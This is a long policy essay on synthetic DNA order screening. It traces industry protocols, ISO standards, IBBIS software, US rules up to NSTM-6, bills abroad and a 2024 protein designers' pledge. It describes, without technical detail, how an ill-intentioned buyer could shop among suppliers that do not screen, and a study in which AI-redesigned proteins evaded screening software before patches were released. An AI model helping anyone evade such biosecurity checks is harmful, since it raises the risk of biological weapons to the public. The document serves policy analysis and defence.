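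No one routinely checks that members do what they have promised. The IGSC has new members run a set of test sequences through their systems when they join, but at the time of Kane and Parker's study it required no testing after that. Seven suppliers evaluated their own systems, and the authorities also audited one in Germany, both with and without notice. Of the 56 organisations Kane and Parker approached, 18 took part, including 14 IGSC members and the IGSC itself. They warn that practice across the industry is probably less rigorous than their results suggest, "perhaps much less rigorous".

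### An international standard and free software

A protocol controlled by an industry group's members is awkward for outsiders to adopt. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published an alternative called ISO 20688-2. Zakaria and colleagues describe it as the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening synthetic DNA orders. It covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. No country has to adopt it, but buyers can write it into contracts and governments can cite it in rules more easily than they could an industry group's protocol.

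The standard left some of suppliers' practical questions unanswered, and in June 2026 ISO received a proposal for a further part on how to carry out the screening section. Its scope includes checks on intended use, record-keeping, audits, intermediaries and benchtop synthesizers (ISO, 2026). The new part would not create legal obligations or define a binding list of dangerous sequences. The project is at the earliest stage of ISO's process, so a finished text is probably years away.

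People have long complained that there is no agreed list of sequences to screen for. Suppliers use different databases, and a firm that flags too many orders loses legitimate customers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that no government has issued a sufficiently detailed standard. To fill this gap, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, toolmakers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

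The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, works to bring screening to suppliers that the IGSC has not reached. According to Epstein and colleagues, it grew out of a 2020 call by the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a common way to screen orders, and it launched in 2024. Its main product, the Common Mechanism, is free, open-source screening software. Experts from four continents helped develop it, and IBBIS chose Switzerland as its base partly so that the software would not seem to serve any one country's interests.

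IBBIS also runs a consortium on screening standards and has written forms for checking customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a short form for every new customer and a longer one only for those who order a sequence of concern. The longer form covers the customer's identity, legitimacy and institutional oversight. Most customers never order such a sequence, so they fill in only the short form.

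### When private standards hold

Free screening software removes one excuse for not screening, but a company still needs a reason to do it. Finnemore and Sikkink would look for that reason in persuasion and the wish to appear legitimate. Maurer (2017), in *Self-Governance in Science*, uses economics to ask which market conditions make private rules stable and enforceable.

Tucker's article applies this kind of reasoning to DNA synthesis. Because synthesis is cheaper at scale, he expected small firms to fail and a limited number of large ones to compete worldwide for the same customers. The biggest customers, drug companies and leading research institutions, could then insist on screening, as AstraZeneca already did. A supplier that skipped screening would lose more than it gained, because screening was a small part of its costs and there were too few illicit orders to sustain a business.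 Maurer concluded that if companies must screen to compete, their screening is not voluntary.

The events of 2009 give this account some support, since the industry's two largest firms tried to lower the standard and failed. But several of Tucker's premises are now out of date. He counted some 50 companies making gene-length DNA, and IFP now counts roughly 200. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) calls the market competitive and fragmented, whereas large buyers' leverage was supposed to come from a consolidated industry.

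Screening costs have also changed. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* warned in 2017 that synthesis was getting cheaper while screening was not, so screening made up a growing share of suppliers' costs and firms that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. Most of the cost of sequence screening came from expert review of ambiguous orders. Sequence screening software is now free or cheap, and checking customers is the larger expense. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. For a $70 gene order, which is at the low end of the usual range, the human check would cost a fifth of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. The actual share is lower because suppliers need not repeat the full check for every order. If AI-assisted checks spread, Tucker's premise that screening is cheap may become true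 again.

Screening is cheap but still costs money, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. IFP points out that there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. A company that weighs the small, certain cost of screening against a remote risk to its own business may well decide not to screen.

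Careless suppliers are a bigger problem for Maurer's account than criminal ones. Tucker was probably right that no firm could survive on illicit orders, but a firm can skip screening and do well on lawful orders from local customers who never ask about it. AstraZeneca has no influence over a company it does not buy from. Buyer pressure works best on suppliers that want large, cautious customers, and those suppliers are the most likely to screen anyway.

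Governments can extend that pressure. IFP mentions a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants, which at the time restricted where recipients could buy DNA. This was Maurer's mechanism, except that the buyers were passing on a government requirement.

### How many suppliers screen

Two figures circulate, about 80% and about 10%, and they measure different things.

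The higher figure is the IGSC's share of the market. Its founders claimed to hold about 80% of world capacity in 2009, and the consortium gave the same figure in 2018, after its membership had grown. NTI infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened, which assumes that orders are roughly proportional to capacity and that no firm outside the IGSC screens. The 80% figure comes from the companies themselves and has hardly changed while the industry has, so it is best read as "most of the market".

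The lower figure, ten per cent, is a share of companies. Zakaria and colleagues, citing IBBIS's 2025 Global DNA Synthesis Map, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. The 69 exclude any firm that screens without saying so publicly, and the 700 include companies that only resell or distribute DNA. Ten per cent is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be much higher. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) describes how the Indian part of the map was compiled, using open-source research and then targeted surveys to confirm the results. It identifies 59 companies in India, of which 31 make custom DNA in the country and 21 are third-party vendors.

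Nobody appears to have published screening rates by country. The best evidence is a count of suppliers and some scattered findings about what they do.

| Place | Companies making custom DNA or RNA (IBBIS map) | Share of about 200 gene-length suppliers (IFP) | Evidence on screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 111 | 25% | Home to several founders of the IGSC |
| China | 77 | 33% | BGI and GenScript belong to the IGSC, but many others do not |
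| India | 31 | No figure | No Indian company belongs to the IGSC, and survey answers point to a lack of sequence screening |
| European Union | No figure | 11% | Some suppliers have screened since the 2000s |
| Africa | No figure | No figure | Researchers interviewed in 15 countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used |

China has more suppliers than the United States in one column and fewer in the other, presumably because the IBBIS map also counts firms that make only short strands. According to ChinaTalk, BGI joined the IGSC in 2017, and Chinese companies and experts have also worked with IBBIS. Namdeo and Ameneiros found that suppliers in India generally ask only for the name of the gene. They could not establish whether the Indian distributors and subsidiaries of IGSC members screen orders there, although an American member may already have screened the orders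 it fills.

### Why high coverage can still fail

A market share of 80% is reassuring about accidents and ill-considered orders, since most customers will deal with a company that screens orders, but much less so about a buyer who is looking for a company that does not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of suppliers screen orders, that their screening never fails, and that a buyer with bad intentions tries ten suppliers at random. The chance that all ten screen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the buyer has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that does not. If 99% of suppliers screened, that chance would still be nearly 10%.

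The calculation depends on the share of companies that screen, not on their share of sales, so small suppliers that contribute little to the 80% figure count as much as the largest ones. It also assumes perfect screening, but testers have found suppliers filling orders they should have stopped.

IFP disputes the conclusion that one careless supplier undoes everyone else's work. The illustration leaves out what happens to the buyer after a refusal. If each refusal has a 50% chance of ending the attempt, because the supplier alerts the police or the buyer gives up, the buyer's chance of success over ten tries falls from 65% to about 18%. That difference is the value of reporting, the step for which Kane and Parker found suppliers least prepared.

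Sentinel Bio's staff and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande built a fuller model of this kind, in which an attacker may give up before trying, find a supplier that does not screen, slip through a weak check, or be caught and try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, but the benefit rose quickly above roughly 50 or 60%. IFP proposes that more than 80% of companies should screen by 2030. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it, because thieves could not tell which cars had one.

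The comparison works only while a buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen, so IFP opposes public lists of those that do. This poses a difficulty for Maurer's account, because a drug company that wants to reward careful suppliers has to know who they are. The IASB's seal was meant to identify them, but a seal also points dishonest customers to the firms without one. Large buyers could ask suppliers in confidence, but small laboratories and members of the public would then have no easy way to know which suppliers screen. IFP prefers a legal duty to screen that covers whole countries, which would leave fewer non-screening suppliers for a list to reveal.

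### The Microsoft study and its disclosure

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software no longer recognised them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the new versions differed enough from known threats to escape software that DNA suppliers relied on. Baker and Church had worried that screening depended on resemblance to known threats.

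The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw tells those who can fix it before making it public. They privately told suppliers, IBBIS and makers of screening software about the problem, and the software makers distributed patches before the paper came out. Namdeo and Ameneiros, one of whom works at IBBIS, report that the patches substantially improved detection but that current tools may still miss some AI-generated sequences.

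Publication raised a second difficulty because the data and code other scientists need to check the result might also help someone evade screening. Microsoft and IBBIS settled on managed access, in which IBBIS holds the sensitive material in tiers according to how hazardous it is. Researchers who request it must say who they are and how they intend to use it. Experts review each request, and approved researchers sign terms of use. The paper remained open to everyone.

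No regulator required any of this, and a statute probably could not have produced the repair faster. The process worked because the people who found the flaw chose to report it, and because a small number of toolmakers serve many of the suppliers that screen. Someone less scrupulous would have had no obligation to wait. The arrangement also lets a non-profit organisation control access to research that others may need to test tools, including the organisation's own software, so much depends on its reviewers' judgement.

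The headlines probably overstated the immediate danger. IFP notes that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests, so a sequence that escapes detection may also fail to work. It adds that people with bad intentions hardly need AI while some suppliers do not screen orders at all, and patching screening software has no effect on those suppliers.

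However, that margin is shrinking. Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests of the updated tools found uneven performance. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the growing abilities of AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are patched further. They remain optimistic about the repairs under way, but accept that screening could become less dependable than they had hoped, and say they would then be willing to give it lower priority.

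## How DNA screening moved from guidance to enforceable rules

From 2010 to 2024 the US government advised DNA suppliers on how to screen orders but did not require screening. In April 2024 it told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement for that rule in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026 as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6).

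### Voluntary guidance, 2010 to 2023

Congress legislated on synthetic DNA before suppliers had their own code of conduct. A 2004 act made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without government permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Epstein and colleagues explain that the act covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus used in the vaccine. Suppliers feared that filling an innocent order could make them party to a serious felony. The seven suppliers that formed a consortium in 2006 wanted to prevent more laws like this, but also wanted sensible regulation in place before anything went wrong.

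In June 2006 a Guardian reporter showed that a member of the public could buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA by post. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule that federal money go only to suppliers that met them. The board also warned that scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. In 2007 officials from several agencies considered the report and chose voluntary guidelines instead, which were easy to revise and needed no new regulator.

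The US health department (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009, eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and received 22 responses. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was the first screening guidance from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It recommended much the same checks as the IGSC protocol, based on the pathogens and toxins on two federal control lists, and advised suppliers to contact the FBI if a customer's answers did not resolve a concern.

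HHS first proposed that suppliers screen only orders of at least 200 base pairs. In public comments, some respondents said that limit was too short and others said it was arbitrary. HHS agreed that the limit was arbitrary and advised suppliers to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but kept 200 base pairs as the shortest dangerous stretch that software should be able to find inside a longer order. It declined to compile a wider database of dangerous sequences because nobody then had an objective way to decide what belonged in it. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than the one they already followed.

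A 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics research centre, found that suppliers widely complied with the guidance. It added that requiring federal grantees to buy only from compliant suppliers would give suppliers a much stronger incentive to comply. The government did not revisit the guidance until 2018, when the White House began a review that soon lapsed. HHS restarted the review in 2020 by asking the public 25 questions. Respondents broadly favoured checking stretches of DNA as short as 40 to 50 base pairs and extending the guidance beyond suppliers, though some worried about the cost to firms that already complied.

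The result, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register 13 years after the original and was still voluntary. ASPR says resellers and laboratories should now check the recipient before passing on a sequence of concern, and keep a record of the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers should check both their customers and the sequences their machines are about to make.

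### The 2024 framework and an 18-month wait

AI prompted the move towards a requirement. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed later in October 2023, called for a screening framework, and the White House science office (OSTP) released it the following April. OSTP's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presents DNA screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while gaining its benefits for biology. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* states that the framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from companies that followed it. The advisory board had recommended such a condition more than 17 years earlier.

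Suppliers attested to their own compliance with the federal screening framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised them that they could use any commercial, open-source or in-house screening tool, and should apply federal technical standards where these existed. The CDC, the federal public health agency, drew up an attestation form, but companies could use their own wording. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is three sentences long. It states that the company complies and will update the statement if anything changes, which gave a university's purchasing office very little to check.

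*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages in which the screening framework was due to take effect. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA) against the federal control lists. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would also look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they came from a listed organism.

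Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement, but OSTP took 18 months. The order also called for a way to cover research that isn't federally funded.

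Meanwhile, specialists disagreed about which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the executive order had cancelled the old requirements. But on 2 October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) still told suppliers that the second stage would begin on 13 October, and that the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already warned in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the market incentive to adopt screening, and had asked Congress to put the funding condition into statute.

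### What NSTM-6 requires

NSTM-6 keeps the condition on grants but makes it harder for a supplier to qualify. According to NTI, to become an Adherent Supplier, a company must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past their checks.

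| | HHS guidance (2010) | OSTP framework (2024) | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice to suppliers | Condition of federal grants | Condition of federal grants, backed by the False Claims Act |
| Shortest stretch checked | 200 base pairs | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening tool | Supplier's choice, with a recommended method | Supplier's choice | Only screeners that NIST has verified |
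| Proof of compliance | None | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with tests by NIST |
| Suspicious orders | Supplier contacts the FBI | Supplier reports them | Screener reports flagged orders directly, and supplier reports unresolved concerns |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Not covered | Covered at the point of sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

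Much of the new policy began in the industry. The IGSC's protocol already called for keeping records for eight years and included a planned move to a 50-letter minimum. The main change is that a public agency will now test whether a company's checks are good enough, whereas the 2024 framework accepted a signed statement.

The new reporting rule also addresses the weakness that Kane and Parker found in industry practice. A company may hesitate to report a customer whose business it wants, and having the screener report directly takes part of that decision away from the seller. For benchtop synthesizers, the control has to be in the machine, so the policy goes beyond what the IGSC's members could have done by screening their own orders. NTI notes that the policy allows limited offline use, under conditions that NIST must verify.

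The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. One researcher's violation can put the whole institution at risk of losing federal funds. The False Claims Act, a fraud statute, backs the policy.

A recent computer security case shows how that law can work. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) reports that two defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, paid $13 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that they had not applied NIST security standards required by their contracts. ILC's former director of security brought the case after raising the problem internally without result, and will receive $2.35 million of the settlement. Insiders brought the cases that led to 11 of the 17 settlements the government has reached under the same cybersecurity programme.

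If DNA screening follows this pattern, enforcement will depend less on inspectors than on laboratory managers and purchasing staff who know what their institution bought. The scientists who learned of He Jiankui's experiment had no comparable reason to speak up.

### Gaps in the policy

*A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, which puts it outside NSTM-6. According to NTI, the policy says that officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but does not explain how.

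Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), a China Science Daily article that relays reporting by *Science* (王, 2026). A company that sells to both universities and private firms may well find one procedure simpler than two. But NTI points out that a company with only private customers has little reason to take on the cost.

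Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy applies only in the United States. A foreign supplier will have to qualify to sell to American grantees, but can still sell unscreened DNA to everyone else. She also worries about benchtop synthesizers already in use, because the rules cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues, whose plan for DNA security depends on secure benchtop machines, wrote the day after the policy's release that, as far as they could tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

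Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer who helped organise the 2025 Asilomar meeting, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he has doubts about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", which may be its most serious practical weakness. No supplier can meet the requirements until NIST has verified at least one screener, so a staff shortage there would delay the rest of the system.

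None of the three opposes the policy, but Esvelt finds some of its key wording vague. He also thinks a determined person could get around a rule based on the length of each order, and he expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gronvall argues more broadly that people can obtain or alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, so the government should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

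It is also only an executive policy. The text calls for a review at least every four years, but a future president could replace it sooner, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

### Why suppliers and AI companies asked for a law

Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes the industry's current approach to screening as largely an honour system. He writes in The Scientist that screening delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, which a competitor that doesn't screen may then win. He argues that some company will eventually decide the revenue matters more than screening. He wants a legal duty to screen, backed by audits and penalties, because he thinks a regulation without them would in effect still be a voluntary guideline.

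Gronvall once made a similar argument for the funding condition, telling the public radio station KBIA that screening would become a commercial advantage if grantees had to buy from companies that screened. NSTM-6 should have that effect among suppliers that compete for grantees' orders, but Gammack's complaint still applies to the rest of the market.

He also signed the 2026 open letter for mandatory screening, which GEN dates to 3 June. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI as other signatories. The signatories argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons, and that screening is one of the most effective and least restrictive precautions available. They also wanted suppliers to keep records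 so that investigators could trace an order.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers and costs model developers little, so the AI executives had little to lose by making this request. They could still be right, but support from suppliers is better evidence that the rules are workable, because suppliers will have to pay for them.

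Large suppliers' support can also have a competitive motive. Hopkins and co-author Ishan Mehta warn of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. A large supplier can spread the cost of lawyers, software and audits over many orders, while a small one may have to raise its prices or close. Hopkins and Mehta propose a competitive market in outside screening services that follow public NIST standards, so that a small supplier can buy screening instead of building its own system. They add that requiring outside screening before anyone can reliably measure how well the tools work could shrink the market, though they believe NIST's methods are now mature enough.

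The burden on small companies will depend largely on which screening tools NIST verifies. It should be modest if they include free software such as the Common Mechanism, but if only a few expensive services pass, small suppliers will depend on those vendors, nearly all of which are American. NIST will also need technical advice from the companies whose products it tests, so those companies could gain too much influence over its decisions even if nobody acts dishonestly.

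Still, major American suppliers don't seem to support regulation only to protect their position. In 2009 Blue Heron and GENEART would not sign a code that let outside experts make key technical decisions, but major American suppliers now endorse a law that would subject them to federal rules. If they wanted only to protect their position, they would probably have preferred to leave the IGSC in charge.

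### Bills in Congress and the states

The Senate bill they support is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. Hopkins calls it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of federal biosecurity powers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

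The bill would replace voluntary federal guidelines and impose penalties of up to $500,000 on individuals and $750,000 on organisations, according to extracts quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a blog post hostile to the bill. Fleetwood objects that the bill would give the government permanent control over the sequences needed to make vaccines as well as viruses. That overstates a bill about screening orders, but the government would write the list of sequences of concern, and a badly drawn list could slow vaccine research.

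A House bill, H.R. 10197, is also bipartisan, sponsored by Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan. ChinaTalk describes it as narrower. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one law that covers resellers and benchtop manufacturers as well as suppliers, and that requires binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years.

Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. The letter's signatories had asked Congress to act in the current session, but NTI now aims for early in the next one, which opens in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse at that point, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Two gene synthesis bills from 2023 lapsed in the same way.

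States have also acted. California has had a law since 2022 on gene synthesis purchases by its public universities, an early and small version of the federal approach. In February 2026 Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced AB 1864, which would require suppliers and equipment makers in the state to screen. Its outcome is unclear, because Hopkins's October 2026 article still lists it as a bill even though the deadline for passing bills in that session was 31 August. The New York legislature has also had a screening bill before it since January 2025.

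### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

In October 2024, the British government published voluntary screening guidance that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It covers sequences and customers, with closer checks where the risk is higher. Hopkins notes that it has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American funding condition.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a much stronger measure, the Biotech Act, which would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to carry out screening, whoever the buyer is. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and companies that failed to comply could face penalties of up to 5% of their annual global revenue. NSTM-6, by contrast, works mainly by putting the buyer's funding at risk. Hopkins expects the Act to be adopted in 2027, when NSTM-6 takes full effect.

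New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening mandatory and leave a regulator to settle the details. The bill has stalled over its more controversial provisions on genetically modified organisms, so the screening requirement could fail even though few people oppose it.

American rules may have more influence abroad than these texts do. Buyers in the United States make 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Hopkins estimates that, once foreign sellers are included, rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. NSTM-6 covers only part of that market, so its reach will be smaller.

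### Did voluntary rules prepare the way for law, or delay it?

The 2004 smallpox act is the best argument for starting with voluntary rules. Congress wrote it before anyone had much experience of screening, and its definition was so broad that the federal advisory board recommended repeal two years later. By 2026, officials had more than 15 years of practice to draw on and knew which checks produced too many false alarms and what records suppliers could reasonably keep. Government and industry had also influenced each other. HHS took account of the industry's protocols in 2010, the IGSC rewrote its own in 2017 partly to help members follow the HHS guidance, and the government then borrowed from both.

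In 2010, Tucker argued in Issues in Science and Technology for voluntary standards reinforced by government policy. The science at the time supported this approach. A National Academies study that year found that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease, so a statute would probably have done little more than set a fixed list of known pathogens.

But the same record also gives good evidence of delay. The advisory board proposed mandatory standards and a funding condition in 2006. A 2007 report by the Venter Institute and two partners listed compulsory use of approved software among its options, and NSTM-6 introduced a version of that idea 19 years later. Voluntary guidance made it easier to wait. Officials chose it partly to avoid creating a regulator, and Gronvall, who welcomed the 2010 text, urged the government to resist calls for stricter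 oversight. Evidence that suppliers mostly complied also made a law seem less urgent, although it provided little information about the companies that did not.

The government could have told grantees in 2010 to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its new guidance, but it didn't make this a condition of funding until 2024. Scientific uncertainty justified waiting for a detailed statute, but not for this condition, which would have required neither an act of Congress nor a better theory of dangerous sequences. HHS could have updated the guidance as the science improved.

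Congress has had bills to consider since 2023, and by 2026 suppliers, AI companies and many biologists publicly supported them, so voluntary rules do not explain the more recent delay. Hopkins blames gridlock, disputes over jurisdiction, and cuts to the health department that stalled its biosecurity work.

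## The protein designers' pledge of 2024

In March 2024, more than 100 protein designers voluntarily promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The White House told federal grantees to do the same the following month. The designers made nine other commitments, several of them about the AI software they build, which rules on DNA orders do not cover.

### From a summit in Seattle to a signed text

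The pledge began at a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in Seattle on 25 October 2023. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, leading academics met people from industry, philanthropy and government, including the White House science office, and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response. The institute then announced that it would help develop voluntary guidelines for researchers, which might include, for example, a duty to report worrying research practices.

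Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that Asilomar was "our explicit model". But scientists went to Asilomar to decide whether to end a pause they had already accepted, whereas the protein designers had no pause when they met and did not adopt one afterwards.

Five days after the summit, President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Samuel Curtis, who helped draft the pledge, recalls in an account published by Rosetta Commons that the order required reports from developers who used more than 10²³ computing operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences. The drafters were working while a binding rule on biological AI models was coming. The voluntary pledge has outlasted the order, which President Trump revoked.

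Ten people prepared the pledge's text, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* (2024): Sarah Carter, Samuel Curtis, Claudia Emerson, Jeffrey Gray, Ian Haydon, Andrew Hebbeler, Claire Qureshi, Nicholas Randolph, Alexander Rives and Lynda Stuart. Most of them worked in policy, ethics, funding or communications. Only Gray, a protein designer at Johns Hopkins University, and Rives, who helped create ESM3, signed the commitments. Five of the others are on a separate list of supporters. The commitments therefore apply mainly to people who did not draft them, although the text grew out of discussions with researchers during and after the summit.

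The organisers released the pledge on 8 March 2024 in Boston at Winter RosettaCon, a regular meeting of the Rosetta Commons consortium. The institute's director, David Baker, and former members of his laboratory founded the consortium in 2003. Its members, from more than 100 laboratories, develop and use shared protein-design software.

### Who signed

According to GeekWire, only active developers of AI for predicting or designing biomolecules may sign the pledge, but anyone may join as a supporter. The Institute for Protein Design describes the signatories as scientists who lead research teams. The pledge therefore leaves out most of the students and junior researchers who run the models and order the DNA, unless their lab head passes the rules on.

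A week after its launch, the pledge had 154 signatures, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). It gained only 32 more over the next 13 months, reaching 186 by 24 April 2025. That does not look like the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe. The narrow eligibility rule may be part of the reason, since the field has a limited number of senior developers.

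The signatories include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, the geneticist George Church, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who helped create Evo. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories. A company spokesperson told GeekWire that DeepMind followed Google's AI principles and had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025, but not Demis Hassabis or John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

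Six signatories gave addresses in China, and none gave one in India or Africa. The 48 supporters are a more varied group, with several people from African public health organisations, Emily Leproust of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, and James Diggans of the IGSC. CEPI's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* puts signatories and supporters together at more than 250 people from over 30 countries. (CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccine development.)

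### Which commitments could an outsider check?

The ten commitments differ greatly in how easily anyone could show that a signatory had broken them. The table groups them on that basis and keeps their original numbers.

| Commitment | Type | Evidence an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that demonstrably screen | Checkable | Purchase records |
| 7. Review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Partly checkable | Whether meetings took place, though not what people said there |
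| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of research | Partly checkable | A discussion of risk in papers and software releases |
| 10. Revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Partly checkable | Dated revisions and teaching materials |
| 1. Do research that benefits society and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Signer's judgement | Little, because the signer weighs harm against benefit |
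| 5. Keep evaluating their software and mitigate all meaningful risks | Signer's judgement | Published evaluations, although the signer decides which risks are meaningful |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | Signer's judgement | Usually none, because reports are rarely public |
| 2. Support the response to outbreaks and other emergencies | Support | Any contribution would count |
| 4. Support better DNA screening | Support | Any contribution would count |
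| 6. Support better ways of evaluating design software | Support | Any contribution would count |

The promise about DNA suppliers comes closest to an enforceable rule. Carter and colleagues suggest that signatories could share a list of suppliers that screen, or that journals could require screening as a condition of publication. An outsider would still need a laboratory's purchase records to find a breach. For American signatories with federal life-science grants, the new White House policy will make much of this promise a condition of funding by October 2027. The promise will then matter mainly to signatories who work abroad or with private money.

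The promise to mitigate "all meaningful" risks has the most bearing on AI models and is among the hardest to interpret. Carter and colleagues do not define "meaningful". They want scientific experts to ask how much a release would add to existing risks. This is a sensible test, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is already public. But each release raises the baseline and makes the next one look less significant, so a series of models could all pass even if together they made misuse much easier.

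Signatories also promise to refrain from research that would "enable misuse of our technologies". Read literally, this promise would rule out publishing almost any powerful design tool. The drafters clearly didn't intend that, because they endorse open release elsewhere.

The duty to report addresses a failure in the gene-edited babies case, where scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans mostly objected in private. A signatory in the same position would have pledged to report them. But the pledge refers only to "appropriate authorities" and names no office. A researcher in Lausanne who suspects a colleague in Boston would have to work out alone who has jurisdiction and whether a suspicion is enough to justify a report.

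Promises of support are easy to keep, but one of them has produced some of the clearest results. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes how two signatories at Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, worked with suppliers and makers of screening software to strengthen DNA screening. It is hard to credit the pledge for this, because people who choose such work might well have done it anyway.

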